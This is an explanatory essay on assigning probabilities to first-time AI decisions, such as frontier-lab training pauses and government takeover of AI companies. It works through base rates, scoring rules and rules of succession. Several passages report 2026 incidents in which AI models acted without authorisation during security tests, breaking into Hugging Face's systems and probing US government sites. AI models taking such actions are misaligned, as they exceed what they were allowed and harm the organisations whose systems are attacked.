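# Assigning probabilities to unprecedented institutional decisions about AI development

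## What is being forecast, and when is a decision without precedent?

Forecasting an unprecedented institutional decision means putting a probability on a choice that a company or a government has never made before. Forecasters usually begin with a record of past cases. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn, and political analysts know how often presidents finish their terms. Some of the largest decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) have little or no such record. Officials, investors and the AI companies still have to plan for these decisions, and a probability is a compact way to state how seriously to take them.

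People have made public forecasts on two questions of this kind: whether, by a given date, a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) will pause training for safety, and whether a government will take control of an AI company or project by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, so anyone can now check some forecasts of a pause against events, but a government takeover has not happened.

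Each question exists in several versions, which differ more than their titles suggest. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) required one of those companies to announce a pause of "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons before 2026. (A training run is the long computation that produces or improves a model.) Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, and the pooled forecast in mid-2025 was 2.5%. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pause "development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Kalshi is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event occurs and read a price of 13 cents as a probability of 13%. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*,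 a listing in a trading app with nearly the same terms, showed 13% in June 2026 for a pause before 1 January 2027.

The government question also comes in different versions. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. The pooled forecast was 20% in autumn 2025, and Metaculus showed 23% in June 2026. Kalshi's contract requires "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030, and PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that tracks such markets, listed it at 37% on 18 March 2026. The extra year probably explains part of the gap, and the different wording and forecasters may explain the rest. The general term "government control" covers any arrangement in which a state directs an AI company or project, with or without owning it. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, is the strongest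 form.

### The terms, in one example

One ordinary forecast illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a teaching text on forecasting, starts with a question, written on 3 November 2021, about whether Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (about 84%) had run their full four years. That percentage is a base rate, the share of a stated set of past cases in which an event happened. The set, here all presidential terms, is the reference class. A forecaster who adopts 84% before considering Biden's age or health is using it as a prior, the probability assigned before considering evidence specific to the case.

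The base rate depends on the reference class. Biden had already served 288 days, and five presidents had left office sooner than that. Excluding those five makes the base rate 49 out of 53, about 92%. Actuarial tables put the chance of death at Biden's age at about 5.1% a year. This is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Someone who faces 5.1% a year survives three years with probability 0.949 × 0.949 × 0.949, about 85%, so the chance of dying within that time is about 15%. The same arithmetic turns a yearly chance of a laboratory pause into a chance by some deadline, so a forecast of a pause means very little without a date.

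Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle whether the answer to a forecasting question is yes or no. They become hard to apply when something happens that the wording does not quite fit. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, a law firm's note on prediction markets, describes bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone, and the exchanges had to decide whether that was a performance. Forecasting questions about AI development can raise the same problem, because words like "pause" and "control" are at least as open to interpretation as "perform".

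Once the outcome is clear, someone has to judge the forecast. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should happen. Checking it takes many forecasts. The Brier score, which goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, can grade a single one. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 13%:

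- if the event happens, the score is (0.13 − 1)² = 0.757;
- if it does not, the score is (0.13 − 0)² = 0.017.

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.757 is a bad score, but it doesn't show that 13% was the wrong forecast. If someone gives a probability of 13% to each of a hundred separate events and exactly 13 happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The forecasts for those 13 events score 0.757, the other 87 score 0.017, and the average is 0.113. Forecasting 0% every time would have averaged 0.13, and forecasting 50% would have averaged 0.25. If an event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Over many questions, forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they actually believe. On a single question luck can outweigh skill, and a forecaster of laboratory pauses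 has very few questions to work with.

### Precedent depends on the description

The forecaster Robert de Neufville points out in an essay for Metaculus that wars, famines and pandemics upend lives and even empires, yet recur often enough for people to estimate their frequency. He thinks the hard cases are events "unprecedented in some important way". That phrase doesn't specify which ways are important, which usually depends on how someone has described the event. A first-time event is one that has not occurred before *under the description used in the forecasting question*.

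How many precedents the laboratory pause has depends on how it is described. "A company halts a risky activity after an accident" has many, such as airlines grounding fleets and drug makers stopping trials. "An AI company holds back a model over safety" has at least one from before 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. "An AI laboratory halts a training run for safety" had no public precedent before 2026. The trade news site Forkast described OpenAI's halt in August 2026 as the first time a frontier laboratory had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns.

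Not everyone agreed that a pause would be unprecedented. In January 2026, a trader complained on the market's page, a copy of which is saved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, that the question was "so weird" because companies "routinely pause development" over safety. Anyone who accepted that would have expected the contract to pay out almost at once, but it had been open for over a year. Much of the disagreement may have been about the meaning of "pause" more than about what laboratories did.

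A pause can clearly meet one question's criteria and only arguably meet another's. Under the Metaculus criteria, as copied in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, even a one-day pause would have been long enough, but it had to cover *all* runs above some size. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Readers could disagree about whether this was a halt to everything above a certain size or a halt to selected projects. Nobody had to rule on it because the Metaculus question had already expired, but the Kalshi wording would not have raised this problem.

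Any event can be described in enough detail to make it new, or loosely enough to give it precedents. No two elections, for example, have the same candidates, economy and weather. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, which sets out the advice of a psychologist who studies unusually accurate forecasters, says that "uniqueness is a matter of degree". Such forecasters looked for comparable cases even when the question concerned the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony or the standoff between a new Greek government and its creditors.

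The way an event is described can also assume the answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author had placed him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No one in that class had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, and Trump's strong polling raised the estimate only to 3%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.94. Someone who defines a laboratory pause as "a company giving up its lead for nothing" will likewise find a base rate of 0%.

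### What sets an institutional decision apart

When a laboratory stops a training run, or a government moves to direct a company, a handful of people decide, and one person's change of mind can determine the outcome. In an election, millions of people choose, so their individual quirks average out in a way that those of a small group do not. Elections also take place on a date known in advance, under rules that produce a declared winner. Earthquakes differ even more from these decisions, because nobody chooses them or can call them off, and seismologists' forecasts have no effect on the fault.

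A small group can also keep its decision private for a while. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August 2026 in the past tense. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. For part of that summer, outsiders may have been forecasting a pause that had already happened.

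Institutions can also reverse their decisions, whereas a president's death in office is permanent and a mortality table counts it once. OpenAI had resumed some of its training by August, then paused training of its latest models again in late September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged. After the first pause, the useful questions are how often pauses occur and how long they last.

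Relabelling is harder to deal with. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent, since he was rejecting a general stop and arguing for a slower pace. But a forecaster still has to decide whether a delay to one training run counts as a pause, when Amodei avoided calling it one and OpenAI spoke of "pacing".

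Labels can also mislead in the other direction. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) relayed online commentators' suspicion that companies could use "paused for safety" to hide training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failing run. Yet all the versions of the pause question quoted above require a safety motive, and the evidence for that motive is mostly the company's own account. Kalshi's rules name the four laboratories themselves, alongside *The New York Times*, as sources for the outcome.

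The people who make these decisions can also read the forecasts. A published 40% chance of a government takeover might push a company into concessions that make a takeover unnecessary, or it might persuade officials that the idea has become respectable. It is hard to say in general which effect would be larger. Insiders could profit from trading on what they know, which is presumably why the terms on Solflare bar the laboratories' employees, and anyone else with material non-public information, from trading. The ban is sensible, but it means that the best-informed people don't help set the price.

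Finally, several institutions may react to one shock. Both companies' summer pauses followed incidents that came to light in July 2026, in which AI models acted without authorisation during security tests. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A shared shock changes the chance that at least one institution acts. If, for illustration, each of three laboratories has a 5% chance of pausing in a given year and they decide independently, the chance of at least one pause is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If they would pause only in response to a shared shock, and all three would then pause, the chance is 5%. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between, and news that one has paused should raise the estimate for the others.

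### Three routes to a number

A forecaster can reach a starting probability by counting, comparing or reasoning from causes. Counting uses the event's own record. Even if the event has never occurred, a formula such as Laplace's rule of succession can turn that record into a probability for the next trial. Comparing uses the record of similar events. De Neufville suggests, for example, that a nuclear war would probably escalate much as conventional wars do. Reasoning from causes, or structural reasoning, starts from the actors, their incentives and powers, and the events that might trigger a decision. De Neufville's example is a pedestrian who sees a car coming and doesn't need accident statistics to judge whether it will hit. For a laboratory pause, one such cause was written down beforehand. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's own safety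 framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. A forecaster could therefore have asked how soon a model would reach that level and whether the company would keep its word.

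## Can a one-off decision have a probability at all?

Counting, comparing and reasoning from causes all produce a probability, but some economists and statisticians have denied that the result means anything when the event has no real equivalent.

The economist Knight distinguished three kinds of probability in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). People can calculate the first kind from first principles, such as the chance that a perfect die lands on six. The second kind requires counting past cases, as insurers do with building fires. Knight called the third kind "estimates", and his example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will form a view of how the expansion will turn out, and of how far to trust that view, but there are too few similar expansions to count. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for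 the kind they can't. The distinction matters to businesses because they can treat a predictable loss as an ordinary cost, as champagne makers do with the fairly constant share of their bottles that burst, but they can't spread a unique gamble over many cases.

Knight didn't think the boundary was sharp. He accepted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone can form a class of similar cases by being loose enough about similarity. He also noticed that an observer can form a class from one person's judgments across all sorts of situations, rather than from similar factory expansions, and see how often that person is right. Knight thought that people in business did this constantly, if informally, when they decided whom to trust, and forecasting tournaments now do it systematically.

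Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied a similar distinction to politics. He did not consider roulette uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain. But about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated one. One way they do this is to rely on the judgment of everyone else, who may be better informed. Somebody who adopts a market's 37% probability of a government takeover is doing this. Keynes warned that such conventional judgments can change suddenly and violently because they have so little basis.

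Keynes had worked out the underlying theory by 1921. He treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He argued that many of these relations have no numerical value and that some can't even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

One of Keynes's examples is close to the subject here because the outcome depended on one person's choice. A woman had lost her chance to compete for one of 12 prizes in a beauty contest with 50 finalists, and she sued the organiser. He argued that her chance of winning could not be calculated because it depended on his own taste. The English Court of Appeal disagreed. One judge reasoned that the average chance was about one in four, and that a lack of precision did not excuse the organiser from paying. Keynes regarded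 this as rough justice because the court could reach a figure only by ignoring some of the evidence, such as the fact that she had come first in her district.

Frequentists go further than either Knight or Keynes. They define a probability as the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long series of repetitions, so a single event doesn't have one. Taken strictly, this rules out even the probability that a particular house will burn down this year, since only a reference class of houses has a rate. The frequentist objection therefore applies equally to a house fire and a laboratory pause. Knight's objection is more specific, because he accepted that insurers can usefully count fires but denied that anyone can usefully count factory expansions.

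### Belief as a betting price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the main reply to these doubts in a 1926 essay. According to Suppes's *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006), Ramsey accepted the frequency theory for physics but did not think it covered all of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar position at about the same time. Both held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the odds at which that person would bet.

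In *Coherence*, Skyrms explains de Finetti's definition of probability with a contract that pays a pound of gold if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's probability for the event is the fraction of a pound of gold that the contract is worth to them. A Kalshi contract works the same way, with a dollar in place of the gold. The definition doesn't require the event to be repeatable.

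The definition does require a person's probabilities to be coherent, meaning that nobody can offer the person a set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together guarantee a loss. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. The two contracts cost $1.02 and together pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens.

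Forecasts with deadlines can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to government control of an AI company before 2029, but 15% to government control of it before 2030. A bookmaker sells her the earlier contract for 20 cents and buys the later one from her for 15 cents, so she starts 5 cents down.

- If the government takes control before 2029, she collects a dollar on the earlier contract and owes a dollar on the later one. She loses 5 cents.
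- If it takes control during 2029, she collects nothing and owes a dollar. She loses $1.05.
- If it does neither, no more money changes hands and she loses 5 cents.

She can avoid this by making the later deadline at least as likely as the earlier one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument assumes a link between what people believe and how they would bet. But people's bets don't always match their beliefs. An investor whose shares would be worthless after a nationalisation might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, even if they believe the chance is only 20%, because the contract works as insurance. If many traders did this, the market price would overstate the probability they believed.

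Coherence also doesn't determine which probability to assign. Someone who gives a pause 1% and no pause 99% is coherent, and so is someone who says 20% and 80%. If both are offered a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if there is a pause, the first expects to lose 9 cents and the second expects to gain 10. De Finetti accepted this because he denied that there was an objective probability for either of them to match. People who start far apart will often move closer as they see the same evidence, but there may be little evidence about a first-time event before it happens. Ramsey and de Finetti did show that a probability for such an event is meaningful, but Keynes could still reply that the evidence doesn't support any particular figure.

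### A range instead of a point

A forecaster who finds Keynes persuasive but still has to give an estimate can use a range, such as 1% to 20%. This is called imprecise probability. Keynes came close to it when he described people placing an argument between two others whose probabilities they could calculate.

The best reason for using ranges is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while another holds red and black balls in unknown numbers. Someone who must give a single probability of drawing red will probably say 50% for both, despite knowing far more about the first urn. A range can record the difference, with exactly 50% for the first urn and anything from nearly 0% to nearly 100% for the second. A first-time event is more like the second urn. If a forecaster says only that there is a 10% chance of a laboratory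 pausing development, that figure looks as well founded as a 10% from a mortality table.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the spread doesn't affect any single bet. Someone who thinks every figure between 1% and 20% is equally likely to be right should pay the same for a contract as someone who is sure of 10.5%. This is true, but a forecaster who can't choose a figure within the range may also have no grounds for calling the figures equally likely. Much of the dispute is about whether that kind of ignorance can be expressed as a probability.

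A range of probabilities can leave a choice unresolved. Suppose a forecaster with a range of 1% to 20% can pay 8 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is a pause. Its expected value is anywhere from 1 to 20 cents, so whether she should buy depends on which figure she uses. She might judge every offer by its worst case, in which she expects to lose 7 cents, so she declines. She is then offered a contract that pays a dollar if there is *no* pause, for 90 cents. In the worst case its expected value is 80 cents, so she declines again. Yet the two contracts together cost 98 cents and were certain to pay a dollar. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar example to argue that probabilities should be single numbers. The forecaster could avoid missing this profit by considering both offers together, but she may not know that the second is coming. A more permissive rule would let her act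 on any figure in her range, but that makes 1% and 20% both acceptable again, and she is no better off than she was with coherence alone.

In practice, a forecaster can give a single number for scoring and for decisions, and a separate range to show how firm its basis is. Anyone planning to rely on the number can treat the range as a warning.

### Scoring forecasts of unique events

Declining to give a number can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

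Friedman and colleagues tested whether numerical probabilities carry information about events of this sort. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions covered topics such as the 2012 Russian presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts, then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for example, everything from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. If the finer distinctions had been arbitrary, rounding would not have worsened the scores on average, and might have improved them by correcting overconfidence.

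The table gives the percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score, averaged over questions, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, as in 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
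| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone forecasts 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to two categories turns the 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625. For forecasters as a whole, rounding exact percentages to seven categories reduced accuracy very little, while rounding to two or three reduced it a lot.

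This is good evidence against the view that numbers for unique political events are meaningless. It is weaker support for fine distinctions near zero, where forecasts of first-time events often lie. Metaculus' 2.5% for a pause before 2026 and the 13% on Solflare for a looser question would both fall into the lowest of the seven equal categories, 0% to 14%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding within that category worsened the average Brier score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%. Friedman and colleagues also tried a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and found that rounding improved both the average and the median. For superforecasters, however, rounding in the same category worsened the average Brier score by 85.8%. A superforecaster's choice of 3% over 10% therefore probably contains information, whereas an ordinary forecaster's may not.

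It is less clear how far any of this applies to events with no close precedent. Russia had held presidential elections before 2012, and North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons. Friedman and colleagues found similar results across regions, topics and time horizons, but none of these measures how new an event is. The forecasts also extended only 76 days ahead on average, and the researchers say they can't use their data to draw conclusions about forecasts several years out. Metaculus' question about government control, by contrast, still had more than three years to run in autumn 2025.

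A forecaster's record does carry over to one-off decisions, at least in part. It forms the class Knight described, made up of one person's judgments on many different matters. If a forecaster has been well calibrated on two hundred political questions, others have some reason to take her 5% for a takeover seriously, even though nobody can check that forecast on its own. Knight added that such trust is usually limited to a more or less defined field, and it is unclear whether skill at forecasting elections and missile tests extends to the decisions of AI companies. How accurate forecasters have been on first-time events is a separate empirical question. Until it is answered, it seems reasonable to take the difference between 2% and 20% seriously and to ignore the difference between 11% and 13%.

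### When a yes can be small or enormous

Even a well-calibrated probability may leave out what people most need to know, which is how much harm or benefit the event would bring. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, has made this objection with several co-authors, most recently in 2022. A yes-or-no forecast counts every "yes" the same, however large the event turns out to be. For some events, such as wars and pandemics, a few extreme cases account for most of the total damage, so someone can forecast very well whether an event will occur and still be badly wrong about how much to prepare for it.

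Laboratory pauses can differ greatly in length, so the probability of a pause is not enough to calculate the expected time spent paused. Suppose the chance of a pause is 10%, and any pause would last two weeks. The expected time is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 weeks. If one pause in ten would instead last two years (104 weeks), the expected time becomes 0.1 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 104), or about 1.2 weeks, which is about six times as long. A forecast only of whether a pause will happen should be 10% in both cases. Government control varies even more, from directing a single project to full nationalisation.

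The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the rounding study, did not dispute that yes-or-no predictions differ from real exposure; he had written about the difference with Taleb in 2013. In their reply to the 2022 critique, he and his colleagues said that the tournaments were designed to improve intelligence analysts' probability judgments, which required questions that would resolve quickly, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They also argued that anyone who recommends costly precautions against a rare disaster is relying on some probability for it, whether or not they state one. They conceded that it was unclear how much their methods could improve judgments about rare events with very large consequences.

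Forecasters can meet part of Taleb's objection by asking several questions instead of one. For example, they could estimate the chance of a pause lasting at least a week, at least a month and at least a year. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so the forecasts can be scored, and together the probabilities give a rough idea of how long a pause might last. The estimates will be least reliable for the longest pauses, because those have the fewest precedents.

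## How much does a record of no occurrences tell us?

As of 1 January 2026, no frontier laboratory had publicly halted a training run for safety. Zero pauses in ten years gives a base rate of 0%, but almost nobody would treat a pause as impossible. Several formulas give a probability above zero from the same record, and their estimates for a pause during 2026 range from under 1% to 27%. The estimates differ mainly because the formulas rest on different assumptions about the event before the record begins.

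### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the oldest of these formulas, the rule of succession, in 1774. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening in every trial, such as a year. Laplace assumed a uniform prior, meaning that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After *n* trials without the event, the calculation goes as follows.

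1. For any given *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Bayes' rule weights each value of *p* by its prior probability times the chance it gave to the record. The prior is flat, so the weights are proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The area under that curve is 1/(*n* + 1), so multiplying by *n* + 1 makes the weights add up to one.
3. The chance of the event on the next trial is the weighted average of *p*, which is (*n* + 1) × ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*, taken from 0 to 1. The integral equals 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), so the answer is 1/(*n* + 2).

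If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens on the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In effect, the forecaster adds two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives someone who was late to both of their first two meetings a 25% chance of being on time for the third. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. *A Natural Law of Succession* puts his record of sunrises at 1,826,213 days, about five thousand years, so the rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow.

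The rule does badly when the record is short. With no record at all, it gives 50%, so it would have given George Washington even odds of resigning.

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and near 1, because many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. After *n* trials with no occurrences, it gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next trial, which is equivalent to adding half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence to the record. After ten years without an occurrence, Laplace's rule gives 8.3% for the next year and Jeffreys's gives 4.5%.

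The rule of three gives an upper limit on *p* instead of an estimate. The limit is the largest *p* at which a run of *n* zeros would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For ten years the limit is 30% a year (26% without the approximation). If the chance of a pause at the laboratories had been 40% every year, the decade without a pause up to 2025 would have had only a 0.6% chance of happening. The rule can't help in choosing between 10% and 0.01%, since both are below the limit.

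### Time does not come in trials

Unlike a series of coin tosses, a period of time has no natural division into trials, and the probability given by Laplace's rule depends on the division chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without seeing an earthquake and want the chance of one in the next decade. Ada counts the past decade as one trial, so her answer is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Byron counts it as ten yearly trials and updates after each further quiet year, so his chance of no earthquake is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, which leaves a 48% chance of an earthquake.

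Ada and Byron have the same data and the same question, so the choice between years and decades shouldn't change the answer. It does because their uniform priors imply different probabilities. Before seeing any data, Ada put the chance of an earthquake in a given decade at 50%, and Byron put it at 91%.

The remedy is to drop trials and put the prior on the hazard rate instead. If the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, the chance of *S* years without the event is e^(−*λS*). With a uniform prior on *λ*, the weights after *S* quiet years are *S*e^(−*λS*). The chance of another *T* quiet years is the average of e^(−*λT*) under those weights:

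∫ *S*e^(−*λS*) × e^(−*λT*) d*λ* = *S*/(*S* + *T*), taken over all positive *λ*.

The chance of at least one event in the next *T* years is therefore *T*/(*S* + *T*). For the seismologists it is 10/20, or 50%. Counting in months instead of years multiplies both *S* and *T* by twelve, so the answer is the same.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula and derive it in several ways. In one, they divide the past decade into *N* trials. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1) for a second decade without an event, which approaches one half as the trials get shorter. In another, they look for a prior on *λ* that stays the same when the unit of time changes, and only a prior proportional to 1/*λ* does. With no events on record, however, that prior puts so much weight on tiny hazard rates that the probability of an event is zero. They fix this by adding one imaginary event,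 which turns the prior into the uniform one used above. They also note that adding the event is equivalent to assuming that the observer is equally likely to be at any point in the whole wait. On that assumption, there is a 50% chance that more than half of the wait is already over.

The imaginary event strongly affects the estimate, as Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge, because it makes very low hazard rates unlikely from the start. The formula always gives a 50% chance of an occurrence within a period as long as the record. A week after a laboratory opened, it would have given a 50% chance of a pause in the following week. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

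### Starting below one half

Davidson (2021) dealt with that second case in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. If each year from 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which Davidson thought absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

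His solution was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, *f*, instead of fixing it at one half. The forecaster imagines 1/*f* past trials, in one of which the event happened, and then adds the *n* real trials in which it didn't. The chance on the next trial is

1/(*n* + 1/*f*).

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule. A smaller *f* lowers the starting probability and also makes the record matter less. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. Her estimate of the daily chance of rain falls to 1/12 if it started at 1/2, but only to 1/60 if it started at 1/50.

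The formula can also include *v*, the number of imaginary events, which controls how quickly the forecaster gives up the starting estimate. The chance becomes 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). Suppose *f* is 1/100 and fifty trials have failed. The chance falls to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if *v* is 1, and to 1/105 if *v* is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, mostly because the resulting updates seemed reasonable to him. Jeffreys's rule is the case where *f* and *v* are both one half.

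To choose *f*, Davidson took several reference classes, worked out what each one implied, and gave more weight to those that seemed more relevant. For AGI he used four:

- Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build suggested an *f* of about 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading.
- Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that *f* should be below 1/130.
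- Researchers were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. Giving each an *f* above 1/100 would predict implausibly many successes in a decade.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year.

He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. That lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. This way of choosing *f* also solves Ada and Byron's problem. If a reference class suggests a 10% chance of success within twenty years, the forecaster can pick whichever monthly or yearly *f* produces that figure.

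Davidson also reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, which Laplace's rule doesn't allow. Under that rule, after *n* trials without an event, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next *z* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1). This shrinks towards zero as *z* grows, so the rule implies that the event will eventually happen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a correction in 1932, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) works out in full. The forecaster starts by giving 50% to "this never happens" and 50% to Laplace's assumptions. After *n* trials without the event, the probability of "never" has risen to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of the event on the next trial is the remaining 1/(*n* + 2) multiplied by Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2), or 1/(*n* + 2)².

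The gap widens over longer periods. After ten quiet trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next eleven will also be quiet, while Haldane's gives 96%. Some people have argued that competition would prevent any laboratory from ever pausing, and Haldane's rule gives that claim some weight without assuming it is true. But the rule's initial 50% for "never" is no better founded than any particular *f*.

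### A laboratory pause in 2026

Suppose a forecaster on 1 January 2026 wants to estimate the chance that any frontier laboratory will pause some training for safety during the year. The estimates below all use a record of no pauses.

| Method | Calculation | Chance of a pause in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous formula, counting from March 2023 | 1/(2.75 + 1) | 27% |
| Continuous formula, counting from OpenAI's founding | 1/(10 + 1) | 9% |
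| Laplace, ten yearly trials | 1/(10 + 2) | 8% |
| Jeffreys, ten yearly trials | 0.5/(10 + 1) | 5% |
| Davidson, ten yearly trials, *f* = 1% | 1/(10 + 100) | 0.9% |
| Haldane, ten yearly trials, even odds on "never" | 1/(10 + 2)² | 0.7% |

The 27% estimate counts from an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Starting there assumes that earlier years carry no information, because hardly anyone had asked the laboratories to pause before then. That is defensible, but it makes the record so short that the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary event. Starting a year later would raise the estimate to 36%.

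The 9% estimate is based on counting every year since the end of 2015 as an equal opportunity for a pause. This is implausible for OpenAI's early years, when few people would have seen a reason to stop any of its training runs. Counting laboratories separately raises the estimate only slightly. OpenAI and DeepMind each contribute ten years and Anthropic about five, which makes 25 laboratory-years without a pause. The three laboratories would add three more in 2026, and 3/(25 + 3) is 11%.

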